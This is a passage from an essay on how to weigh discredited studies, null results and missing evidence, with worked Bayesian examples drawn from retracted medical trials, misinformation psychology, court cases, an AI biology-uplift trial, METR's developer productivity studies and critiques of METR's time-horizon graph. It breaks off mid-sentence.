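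"Probing the Improbable" suggests estimating how likely an argument is to be sound by assessing its background theory, the model built on that theory, and the calculations separately. In 1954 American bomb designers understood the relevant physics but left the decay of one ingredient, lithium-7, out of their model. The bomb exploded with a force of 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. If a forecast's theory has a 50% chance of being adequate, its model a 50% chance if the theory is, and its calculations an 80% chance of being correct, the forecast has only a 20% chance of being sound, even though each part has at least an even chance. An adequate theory need not be true, only accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's mechanics is for most purposes. Finding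 an inaccuracy in a forecasting model is therefore not enough to show that the model is unsound in this sense.

The formula also works for the study that had a 90% chance of being reliable. The claim is 79% probable if the study is reliable and 30% probable if it is not. The positive result lowers the chance that the study is reliable to 81%, so P(A) must be 81%. The formula then gives 0.79 × 0.81 + 0.30 × 0.19, or about 70%, as before. Using 90% would give 74%, which is too high. Similarly, if a forecasting model's output seems incredible, that is already a reason to think the model is less likely to be sound.

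### Flaws whose direction is known

An unreliable study in Bovens and Hartmann's sense is no better than a random device. Many flawed studies are more informative than that, because we know which way the flaw pushed the result. Similarly, a bathroom scale that reads two kilos too heavy is still useful to someone who knows to subtract two kilos.

In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. As Ord and colleagues point out, he left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet. A planet with an extra source of heat takes longer to cool, so this omission made his estimate too low. Someone who learned of it in 1905 had reason to think the Earth was older than Kelvin had calculated, and would have lost that information by throwing the calculation away. They still wouldn't have known how much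 older. Kelvin had also treated the Earth's interior as solid, and the engineer John Perry had argued in 1895 that the planet could be far older if heat moved more easily inside it. The accepted figure today is about 4.5 billion years.

A flaw of this kind calls for correcting s and f in the likelihood ratio while leaving r unchanged. Suppose the study of the 30% claim is certainly reliable in every other way, but the researchers knew which patients had taken the drug and tended to see improvement in them. A critic calculates that a false claim would therefore have produced a positive result 30% of the time, not 10%. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 3, and the probability of the claim falls from 79% to 56%. A bias can also work against the claim, and discovering it can then make a positive result more convincing. If the bias had reduced s to 0.6 and f to 0.02, the likelihood ratio would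 be 30 and the probability of the claim would be 93%.

Correcting a flawed argument sometimes leaves its conclusion unchanged. Before physicists started the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York State, some people feared it might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One reassuring argument was that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions in space, many far more violent, without destroying the Moon or the stars we can see. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in this reasoning. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weak evidence about how dangerous such collisions are. After correcting for this, they still put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year. Ord and colleagues add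 that the correction depends on a complex model of how planets form, and could be wrong too.

### Several studies with the same flaw

Suppose two studies of the 30% claim come out positive, and each is 90% likely to be reliable. If a fault in one would tell us nothing about the other, we can multiply their likelihood ratios. The result is 5.5 × 5.5, or about 30, which makes the claim 93% probable. But if both research teams used the same method, so that the studies are either both reliable or both unreliable, the likelihood ratio for the pair is

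[0.9 × 0.9² + 0.1 × 0.7²] / [0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.7²]

which is about 13, and the claim is 85% probable. Criticism then makes the gap much wider. A critic who shows that one of two separate studies is worthless leaves the claim at 70%, because the other study still supports it. If he shows that a shared method is worthless, the claim goes back to 30%, and it would do so even if twenty teams had used the method.

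Bovens and Hartmann found that a shared method is sometimes an advantage. Suppose each study has a 30% chance of being reliable, and unreliable studies come out positive 10% of the time. Two positive results then raise the probability of the claim to 83% if they come from separate methods, and to 91% if they come from the same method. An unreliable method that rarely gives a positive result is unlikely to give two in a row, so the second result is good evidence that the method works.

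The opposite can happen with a method that, if unreliable, nearly always gives positive results. Suppose an unreliable method gives a positive result 90% of the time whether or not the claim is true, while a reliable one does so 30% of the time if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. If the method is 30% likely to be reliable, the first positive result raises the claim's probability from 30% to 32%. The second lowers it to 31%, because it does more to suggest that the method is unreliable than to support the claim.

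In *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, Claveau criticises the model for treating unreliable sources as random. This matters most when one method is used repeatedly. A biased method can produce the same wrong answer every time, so consistent results are no evidence that it works.

A conclusion is much more secure when the arguments for it could fail for different reasons. In 2008 two physicists gave three arguments that any black holes produced by CERN's Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. Several theories imply that such black holes would decay at once. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would then already have produced dangerous ones. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will last anyway, or have destroyed old stars that astronomers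 can still see. Ord and colleagues describe each later argument as covering part of the risk that the previous one had failed.

### Retracted trials and contaminated priors

Returning to the prior is the right response only if the prior wasn't based even partly on the discredited work. For example, a doctor might think there is a 10% chance that a drug works. She reads a treatment guideline that relies on a certain trial, and goes up to 30%. Then she reads the trial itself, doesn't notice that it is the same evidence, and goes up to 70%. When the trial turns out to be fraudulent, she returns to 30%, her estimate before reading it, but she should return to 10%, because the guideline relied on the same trial.

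In *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (*BMJ*, 2025), Xu, Fan and colleagues traced how far retracted work had spread through medicine. They started with 1,330 retracted randomised trials, in which researchers had reported assigning patients to treatments by chance. Figures from these trials had been used in 847 systematic reviews, which collect the trials on a question. The reviews contained meta-analyses, which combine the trials' results into a single estimate. The team reproduced 3,902 of these meta-analyses exactly, then recalculated each one without the retracted trials.

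The direction of the effect changed in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, for instance from benefit to harm, and its size changed by more than half in 15.7%. Statistical significance changed in 16.0%, meaning the result crossed the usual line between effects that chance could easily explain and those it could not. Both direction and significance changed in 3.9%, and neither changed in about four fifths. Retracted trials typically made up only about a sixth of the trials in a meta-analysis, so plenty of other evidence often remained. Results changed more often in meta-analyses with fewer trials.

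Removing retracted trials can reverse the direction of a result without supporting the opposite conclusion. One review combined 19 trials of two anti-nausea drugs and found nausea 1.36 times as common with droperidol as with granisetron, with a confidence interval from 1.05 to 1.77. Only three trials remained after the retracted ones were removed. They gave a figure of 0.94, with a confidence interval from 0.67 to 1.33, so nausea might be a third less common with droperidol or a third more common. The remaining trials neither supported nor refuted the claim that granisetron works better.

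The percentages also do not measure how misleading the retracted trials were, because removing sound trials from a small meta-analysis would change some results too. Xu and colleagues found about as many changes where the retraction notices mentioned no problem with the data as where they mentioned one. Earlier findings differed on how much retractions matter. *The relationship between methodological quality and the use of retracted publications* cites one study in which removing the retracted work made no significant difference to the results, and another in which it changed more than half of 22 meta-analyses.

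In 5% of the meta-analyses that Xu and colleagues examined, every trial had been retracted. One of these meta-analyses had compared droperidol with a placebo and found no increase in dizziness. An American anaesthetists' society cited the review containing it in a 2014 guideline, which called the safety of anti-nausea drugs "well established". The guideline also appealed to a large amount of other data, but a doctor who relied on it may have based part of her prior on trials she had never heard of. Altogether, 157 guidelines and similar documents drew on reviews whose conclusions depended heavily on retracted trials. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* reports that only 5% of systematic reviews were corrected after retractions. Xu and colleagues found that 38% of the reviews they examined were published after at least one of the included trials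 had been retracted.

### The continued influence of withdrawn information

People also keep relying on information after they have heard that it was wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect* describes a well-known experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert in which participants read a news report about an invented warehouse fire. The report first blamed carelessly stored volatile materials, and later withdrew that explanation. Participants acknowledged the correction, but still drew on the withdrawn explanation when they answered questions about the fire. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect*, Johnson and Seifert (1994) found that people who read the correction immediately relied on the withdrawn explanation just as often as those who read it later. This suggests that the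 effect does not depend on how much people had built on the explanation before it was corrected.

Many such experiments include a group that never reads the false explanation, whose answers show roughly what people would believe without it. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* reports that a correction usually reduces people's reliance on the false explanation, but often not to that group's level. Greitemeyer's *Article retracted, but the message lives on* used the same approach with a real retracted study, which had claimed that people behave more kindly when they are higher up, for example after riding up an escalator. According to Zwaan (2014), some participants read about the finding and then learned that the article had been retracted because its data were fabricated, but they still believed in the finding.

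A recent review, *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, offers one explanation for why people keep relying on discredited claims. People build a causal story of what happened, and a correction that removes the cause without supplying another leaves a gap, so they fall back on the cause they know. A critic who discredits a study without offering another explanation leaves the same kind of gap.

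Some continued influence from a retracted claim may be reasonable. A reader might think that a newspaper would not have mentioned volatile materials without some reason, or might distrust the correction. To rule out such explanations, Gonçalves, Libgober and Willis (*Retractions*, 2025) designed an experiment in which the right answer could be calculated. Participants had to judge whether a "truth ball" in a box was blue or yellow. The box also held "noise balls", half blue and half yellow. Balls were drawn one at a time and put back, and participants saw each ball's colour but not whether it was the truth ball or a noise ball. Then they either saw another draw or learned which kind of ball an earlier one had been. Learning that a blue ball was noise should cancel the evidence from that draw, just as drawing a new yellow ball would. Yet participants changed their beliefs only about half as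 much when they learned that an earlier ball was noise as when they saw an equivalent new draw.

Participants in this experiment had no motive to defend a belief about a blue ball. Gonçalves and colleagues think retractions are harder to reason about because a retraction means something only in combination with the evidence it withdraws. Participants took longer over retractions and made more mistakes. The continued influence effect is less consistent in other settings. *Did he or didn't he?* tested it on people's impressions of a man said to have had an affair with his best friend's wife, and the results were mixed.

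Participants in the ball-drawing experiment did better when the withdrawn draw was the most recent one, because they could return to the belief they held just before it. Readers of a study can do the same if they write down how probable they think its claim is before they look at the result.

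## When does a failed case count against the claim?

Discrediting a study usually lowers confidence in its claim only to what it was before the study. It lowers confidence further if it also reveals that nobody has good evidence for the claim, when somebody would probably have found some by now if the claim were true.

A man who has lost his keys thinks there is a 50% chance they are in his car. If he searches the car thoroughly in daylight and doesn't find them, they are probably somewhere else. If he only glances through the window at night, he learns almost nothing, because he would probably have missed them even if they were there.

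### How much missing evidence counts

Let p be the probability of finding good evidence for a claim if the claim is true, and q the probability of finding it if the claim is false. (q is usually above zero, because chance and error sometimes produce convincing evidence for false claims.) The probability of finding none is then 1 − p if the claim is true and 1 − q if it is false. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of finding nothing:

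likelihood ratio = (1 − p) / (1 − q)

Suppose the claim has a prior probability of 50%, or odds of 1, and q is 0.05. If p is 0.8, the likelihood ratio is 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21, and the claim's probability falls to 17%. If p is only 0.1, the ratio is 0.9 / 0.95, or about 0.95, and the probability falls only to 49%.

| Chance of finding good evidence if the claim is true (p) | Probability of the claim if nobody finds any | Probability of the claim if somebody does |
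|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 17% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 34% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 49% | 67% |

If a search is more likely to find evidence for a claim when the claim is true than when it is false, finding nothing lowers the probability of the claim at least slightly. Absence of evidence is therefore evidence of absence, but it is weak evidence when the search was unlikely to find anything even if the claim were true.

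Failed searches that are each weak evidence against a claim can add up. Suppose five people search independently, and each has a 30% chance of finding good evidence if the claim is true and no chance if it is false. If all five fail, the likelihood ratio is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17, which lowers the claim's probability from 50% to 14%. If all five used the same insensitive instrument, the last four failures would add little to the first.

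The value of p explains why a lack of sound evidence counts much more against the claim in one of the discredited papers discussed earlier than against the claim in another. If the MMR vaccine caused a large share of autism cases, a study of 537,303 Danish children would almost certainly have detected it. But when MIT disowned Toner-Rodgers's paper, few people had run a randomised experiment on AI tools in an industrial laboratory. Even if such tools greatly speed up research, there was little chance that a sound experiment would already have shown it, so the lack of one hardly counted against the claim.

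### Arguments from ignorance

Logic textbooks have often treated reasoning from missing evidence as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. A typical example is "Ghosts exist because nobody has proved that they don't." The psychologists Mike Oaksford and Ulrike Hahn pointed out in 2004 that some arguments of this kind are much better than others. In *Damned by Faint Praise*, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009) give the example of a drug considered safe because the British Medical Association has found no evidence of side effects. Doctors look for side effects and usually notice serious ones, so finding none is some evidence that the drug is safe. Nobody knows how to prove that there are no ghosts, so people would have failed to prove it whether or not ghosts exist.

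A railway timetable is an extreme case. It lists every station where a train stops, so if Oxford is not on the list, the train does not stop there. Most sources of information are less complete, and Hahn and Oaksford developed a version of Bayes' theorem that allows for any degree of completeness. In their version, a search may find evidence for the claim, evidence against it, or nothing on the subject. If h is the claim, ¬h its denial and n finding nothing, the likelihood ratio is P(n|h) / P(n|¬h). This is the same calculation as before, except that evidence against the claim no longer counts as finding nothing.

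### A weak case from a well-informed advocate

Harris and colleagues used this formula to explain how praise can harm the person it describes. James applies to study mathematics at university, and his maths teacher writes only that he is punctual and polite. Neither quality makes him a worse mathematician, but a maths teacher would normally mention it if he were good at maths. Suppose the teacher would leave the subject out 10% of the time if James were talented and 70% of the time if he weren't. The likelihood ratio of the omission is then 1/7, which lowers the probability that James is talented from 50% to 12.5%. A tutor who hardly knows James would probably leave the subject out whether or not he was talented. If the tutor did so 90% of the time when he was and 95% when he wasn't, the probability would fall only to about 49%. If the writer preferred to report weaknesses, the omission might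 even count in James's favour.

They tested this account on 95 students at Cardiff University, who read a fictional application and rated from 0 to 100 whether James should get a place. One group then read a comment from the teacher who had taught James maths throughout his A-level course, saying that he was "punctual, and always did his best to look smart". Their average rating fell from 58. Another group read the same comment from a tutor who met James once a term, and their ratings did not reliably change. A third group first read the teacher's warm praise of James's mathematical ability, and the remark about punctuality then raised their ratings further.

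The students also estimated how likely the teacher or tutor was to mention James's ability. Harris and colleagues put these estimates into Bayes' theorem and compared the resulting predictions with the actual ratings. The correlation was 0.43, where 1 would be a perfect match. They called this a good fit, but it means the predictions explained less than a fifth of the variation in the ratings.

A discredited study can count against its claim in the same way. If a well-informed advocate offers one study as the best support for her position, and it turns out to be worthless, we learn that she probably had nothing better. Our confidence in the claim should then fall below the prior. If she had merely come across the study in a newspaper, we would learn nothing from its failure about the rest of the evidence.

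### The weak-evidence effect

People also lose confidence in a claim after hearing weak evidence for it when they have less reason to. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman called this the weak-evidence effect in a 2011 paper. *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief* describes one of their questions. Participants read that widespread use of hybrid and electric cars could reduce carbon emissions, then judged how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric in 2025. Some also read that the Senate had passed a bill with a $250 tax credit for buyers of these cars. They gave lower estimates than the rest, although other people who saw the sentence about the credit by itself rated it as evidence for wider adoption. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) described another question, about the Republicans' chances of winning the House of Representatives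 in 2010, in which the weak evidence was a Colorado newspaper's endorsement of one Republican candidate.

Fernbach told ABC News (2011) that people focus too much on the weak evidence and so neglect other facts. Participants in all five experiments had to answer quickly. Someone who reads about the tax credit may think about how little $250 would achieve and forget fuel prices and better batteries. That is a mistake, since those other causes are as strong as before. But participants may also have assumed that the experimenters would mention their strongest evidence, in which case lower estimates would make sense.

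In *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) designed a game to test whether such assumptions matter. Two contestants can see five sticks, each one to nine inches long, and each contestant shows one stick to a judge. One contestant earns a reward if the judge decides that the sticks average more than five inches, and the other earns one if the judge decides that they average less. Before playing the judge, participants said which stick they expected each contestant to show.

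Of the 723 participants, 485 expected contestants to show the stick that best supported their case. When these participants saw only a weak one, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", they leaned against the contestant's claim. Their average answer was 34.7 on a scale from 0 to 100, where 50 was neutral. The other 238 expected contestants to start with a weaker stick, and their average answer was close to neutral, at 50.1.

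The first group's reaction was reasonable, given what they expected. If the contestant always shows the longest stick, a six-inch stick means that none is longer than six inches. Assuming each stick is equally likely to be any whole number of inches from one to nine, the chance that the average length is above five inches is then less than 3%. If the contestant had picked the same stick at random, seeing it would have raised that chance from 47% to 54%.

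Weak evidence counts against a claim only if the person who offers it probably knew of any stronger evidence, wanted to persuade us and was free to choose what to present. A doctoral student who had the resources for only one small study had little choice about what to present. Her weak result is still weak evidence for her claim, and treating it as evidence against the claim would be a mistake.

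### False explanations in court

In *Bose*, the loudspeaker case, the US Supreme Court held that disbelieved testimony is normally not enough to support the opposite conclusion. Sixteen years later, in *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products, Inc.* (2000), it allowed a jury to draw the opposite conclusion from an explanation the jury disbelieved. The company said it had dismissed Roger Reeves, a 57-year-old supervisor, for poor record-keeping. Reeves gave evidence that his records were accurate and that a manager involved in the decision had made insulting remarks about his age. The jury found that the company had dismissed him because of his age.

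An appeals court overturned the verdict. It accepted that the jury might have had good reason to disbelieve the company, but thought this did not show that age was the real reason for the dismissal. The manager had not made the remarks in direct connection with the dismissal, and two of the others who had recommended it were over 50.

The US Supreme Court unanimously disagreed with the appeals court. It said that once a jury has rejected the employer's explanation, discrimination may be the most likely alternative, because the employer is "in the best position to put forth the actual reason". The same reasoning applies to the maths teacher, who would have mentioned James's talent if there had been any. Suppose a juror thinks there is a 30% chance that a company discriminated. If companies that discriminate give a false explanation 60% of the time, and others do so 10% of the time, a false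 explanation has a likelihood ratio of 6 and raises the probability of discrimination to 72%. That is enough in an ordinary civil case, where the employee only has to show that discrimination is more likely than not.

A jury may find discrimination if the employer's explanation is false, but it does not have to. The employee must also have established the basic elements of a case, as the US Supreme Court had already held in *St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks* (1993). Even then, a false explanation may not be enough, for instance if other evidence shows that the company was hiding an embarrassing but lawful reason. Bose's case was weaker because an honest mistake could explain Seligson's testimony and the law demanded stronger proof.

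### Null results, power and equivalence tests

A null result is a study's failure to find a statistically significant effect. Researchers usually call an effect significant if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995), the statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland warned doctors not to conclude from a null result that a treatment has no effect. One of their examples was a trial comparing a drug with an injection procedure for internal bleeding. The drug stopped the bleeding in 84% of patients and the procedure in 90%, and the researchers concluded that the two worked equally well. But they had tested only 100 patients, after calculating that a proper comparison would need 1,800. The 95% confidence interval ran from a 7-point advantage for the drug to a 19-point advantage for the procedure.

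A study's power is the probability that it will find a significant effect if an effect of a given size exists. Power is p in the earlier formula, and the 5% chance of a false alarm is q. A null result from a study with 80% power lowers the probability that such an effect exists from 50% to 17%. With 10% power, the probability falls only to 49%. Since power depends on the size of the effect, the same null result can be strong evidence against a large effect and almost no evidence against a small one.

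The confidence interval is usually more informative than "not significant" because it shows which effects remain compatible with the data. According to TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code*, Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard found that developers produced 30% more code with AI, but found no statistically significant improvement in completed software. They also found that the average code review took 10.5 days instead of seven, which supports their explanation that reviewing had become the bottleneck. Only the confidence interval could show whether the slower reviews had cancelled all of the gain or most of it.

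Researchers who want to show that an effect is small can use an equivalence test. Before collecting data, they set two limits, the smallest increase and the smallest decrease that would matter. They then test whether the data rule out effects at or beyond each limit, usually by checking whether a 90% confidence interval falls inside the limits. If both tests succeed, the true effect probably lies between the limits, even if it isn't exactly zero. Regulators use this method for generic drugs, and typically require that the interval for the amount absorbed lie between 80% and 125% of the original drug's. If only an effect in one direction would matter, one limit is enough. Hviid and colleagues' 2019 Danish study of the MMR vaccine would pass a one-sided test with any limit above a 2% increase in autism diagnoses, because that was the top of its 95% confidence interval.

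### AI help for novices in a biology laboratory

A trial with a null result has become part of the dispute over whether AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025, they spent eight weeks on five tasks that model the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using materials chosen for safety. Nobody taught them the techniques, but everyone could use the internet. A randomly chosen half could also use the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off.

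The trial mainly measured how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). When planning the trial, the researchers had assumed that 40.4% would succeed with AI and 18.8% without it.

The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have reduced the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. This range includes the doubling that the trial was meant to detect. Hong and colleagues calculated that, because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, and 73% to detect a tripling. If a doubling of the odds and no effect were equally likely before the trial, the null result lowers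 the probability of a doubling from 50% to 40%. The same calculation for a tripling lowers its probability from 50% to 22%.

We can learn much more from the same nine successes about the difference in percentage points. A rough calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from about 10 points lower with AI to about 7 points higher. This is strong evidence against anything like the 22-point gain the researchers had planned for, at least with these models and these tasks. A gain of a few points remains possible, and could still matter if many people tried.

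The researchers then pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that there was an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. (A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the model's assumptions.) The group with AI also did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, a difference that just missed significance, and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers chose the pooled analysis only after low completion rates had weakened the planned comparison, so it deserves less weight than an analysis planned in advance.

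The trial therefore leaves open whether AI in mid-2025 gave novices no help, a little help or even twice the chance of success at a typical task, though it makes a tripling improbable. It did not test later models, people with more practice at using AI, or a complete project, which would also require obtaining the materials and setting up a laboratory. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, but better models could change that. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate of the risk.

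### Experienced programmers with and without AI

METR's 2025 trial of AI programming tools, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), found a significant effect in the opposite direction from the one almost everyone had expected. The researchers recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging about two hours each, and the researchers decided at random whether AI tools could be used on each one. Developers who used AI mostly worked with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet through Cursor, a code editor.

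Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had predicted that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had saved them 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

This result is direct evidence against the claim that AI was saving these developers a fifth of their time, not just a lack of evidence for it. It is much weaker evidence about other programmers. Becker and colleagues found signs that AI had performed poorly because the developers knew their projects so well and because the projects were so large, averaging more than a million lines of code. They wrote that AI might bring substantial gains on small new projects, and that later models might speed up even the developers they had studied.

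One participant reported in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had not submitted tasks that seemed too important or too daunting to do without AI, in case the researchers made him do them that way. If AI would have helped most with those tasks, leaving them out made it look less useful than it was.

This problem became much worse in METR's second study, which began in August 2025. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) reported that more developers were refusing to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they were holding back some tasks for the same reason as the earlier participant. One developer finished none of the tasks he had to do without AI. Others ran several AI agents at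 once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken.

The second study (METR, 2026) covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Neither result was statistically significant, but that is poor evidence against a large speed-up, because the developers and tasks that would have shown one were often missing. METR thought its estimates of the speed-up were probably too low for that reason. It also thought developers were probably getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but called its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

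The second study's null result is also compatible with a change since the first. Developers in the first trial took an estimated 19% more time with AI, while those who returned for the second took an estimated 18% less. If the two estimates were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time, by a rough calculation from the published intervals. Some of the gap may have arisen because the pay was lower, the tasks were different or only ten of the original 16 developers returned. Still, the two studies together support the view that the slowdown of early 2025 had shrunk or disappeared for developers like these, though they do not show how much faster AI was making programmers by early 2026.

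Programmers' own estimates in the first trial got even the direction of the effect wrong, which is also a reason to be careful with such estimates. METR (2026) later surveyed people about how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work. It described surveys as a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence, flawed because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

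## What did the criticism of METR's time-horizon graph show?

Some critics of METR's time-horizon graph dispute how long the time horizons are, and some dispute how fast they grow. Others doubt that the results apply to work outside the test, or that the growth will continue. A flaw that seriously undermines one of these claims may hardly affect another, so we need to know which step of METR's method each criticism concerns.

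### How METR makes the graph

Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the method in March 2025 to compare models as far apart as GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could write complex programs. No existing test was both easy enough for GPT-2 and hard enough for Claude. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that they therefore combined three sets of tasks and used the time people take to complete them as a common scale. Witkin counts 170 tasks in this first version. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, 97 are from a collection called HCAST and take from about a minute to 30 hours, and seven are AI research problems that take at least eight hours.

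One of the longest tasks is to write a program that handles payments from different time zones in different currencies without processing any twice. The instructions are 3,000 words long. Marcus reports in *The latest AI scaling graph* that experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes to complete it.

METR takes the geometric mean of the times of everyone who completed a task. If two people take one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is the square root of 1 × 4, or two hours, whereas the ordinary average is two and a half. If METR has no successful human attempt at a task, a researcher estimates the time.

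Each AI model then attempts each task, typically eight times, and METR scores every attempt as a pass or a fail. Models pass short tasks more often than long ones, and METR fits a curve to this decline. METR gave the formula in an analysis of its own method in March 2026. It can be rearranged as

odds of success = (h / t)^β

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a task takes exactly as long as the time horizon, h / t is 1 and so are the odds, which means a 50% chance of success.

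The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reported METR's first estimates for the model as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. An 80% chance means odds of 4, so (289 / 27)^β = 4, which makes β about 0.58. The same curve gives the model a 71% chance on a one-hour task and a 30% chance on a 20-hour task. A model with a time horizon of nearly five hours can therefore fail at shorter tasks and succeed at longer ones.

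Finally, METR plots each model's time horizon against its release date, on a scale where every doubling takes up the same height. If the points lie along a straight line, the doubling time is constant.

METR has changed the tasks twice. In January 2026 it enlarged the collection to about 230 tasks and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of the 33 models it had measured before (METR, 2026). The new estimates mostly fell within the old confidence intervals, but they were lower for older models and higher for recent ones, which cut the doubling time since 2024 from 109 days to 89. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published results from a further version, TH2, with much longer tasks. METR now reports a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or roughly 110 days.

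### The level of the time horizons

Witkin mainly criticizes METR's measurements of how long tasks take humans. METR recruited 140 engineers for HCAST, and the first version of the graph used 286 of their successful attempts. He argues that hourly pay encouraged the engineers to work slowly. METR also paid bonuses for speed, but only the fastest person on each task received one, so Witkin thinks the average engineer still gained by taking longer.

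That is less clear than he suggests. The speed bonus was the full hourly rate multiplied by the average time everyone took. On a task averaging four hours, an engineer earning $80 an hour would get a $320 bonus for being the fastest, or $80 for working another hour. Finishing an hour sooner would pay if it raised the engineer's chance of winning the bonus by more than 25 percentage points. With about three people timed on each task, it might do so for someone close to the fastest time but not for someone much slower.

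Witkin has stronger evidence from METR itself, which found that the maintainers of its software completed tasks taken from that software 5 to 18 times faster than the engineers it had timed. METR also watched recordings of 50 attempts and found that people spent over a quarter of their time reminding themselves of things such as how to set up a network connection. If experts were 5 to 18 times faster on every task, a 12-hour time horizon would shrink to between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours of expert work.

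Whether this is an error depends on what the number is for. A company that wants to know if AI can replace its engineers should compare AI with people who know the company's code. A newly hired programmer is closer to the people METR timed. In a list of the graph's limits that METR published in January 2026, one of the original paper's main authors accepted that top engineers would be faster, but thought consistency mattered most.

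Another choice made the time horizons too short. METR's times leave out people who gave up or failed, who might have needed longer than those who succeeded. METR excluded them on the grounds that people often failed for irrelevant reasons. In the November 2026 reanalysis, ErnestScribbler found that accounting for failed attempts raises time horizons by 28% to 47%.

METR made one outright statistical mistake. Until March 2026, its fitting procedure included an unnecessary penalty on steep curves, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, which passes most tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, so the estimated time horizon was too long. After correcting this, METR tested how much other reasonable changes mattered. The table gives its results, along with the reanalysis's result for failed attempts.

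| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent models' 50% time horizons |
|---|---|
| Removing the penalty on steep curves | Up to 20% lower |
| Fitting a different kind of curve | Up to 35% lower |
| Treating every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task | 10–15% lower |
| Correcting for random error in the human times | Perhaps 30% lower, possibly 0–60% |
| Using only unpublished tasks | Mostly within 5–10%, but 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6 |
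| Including failed human attempts | 28–47% higher |

The choice of curve matters because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the model's 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though this hypothetical version was better than the real one. Without those failures, the best-fitting curve stays high for longer and then drops more steeply.

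Random errors in the human times also make the time horizons of the best models too long. METR estimated that 80% of single timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When many tasks are timed this roughly, the ones with the longest recorded times tend to be those whose times came out too long by chance. To estimate the size of the effect, METR added more random error, measured how far the time horizons moved, and extrapolated back to a case with no error. It considers the resulting estimate very uncertain.

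Most of these changes leave a model's time horizon inside METR's published confidence interval, which for Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's January list says its author had "no idea" whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. The criticism of the timings and the fitting therefore gives reason to doubt any precise time horizon, though METR never claimed much precision. The criticism hasn't shown that the time horizons are much too long by METR's own definition.

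Witkin also objects, correctly, that the intervals for time horizons ignore uncertainty in the human times. He expected the intervals for those times to be enormous. When ErnestScribbler included the uncertainty, the intervals for time horizons became only 14% wider. A single task's time may be badly wrong, but random errors in about 230 tasks largely cancel out. An error shared by all the timings could shift time horizons by much more, because it would not cancel out.

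### The doubling time

Defenders of the graph reply that its slope matters more than its level. That reply works if every human timing is too long by the same factor, but not if the error is uneven. Suppose the best time horizon grows from h₁ to h₂, and the recorded times are c₁ times too long for tasks near h₁ and c₂ times too long for tasks near h₂. Then

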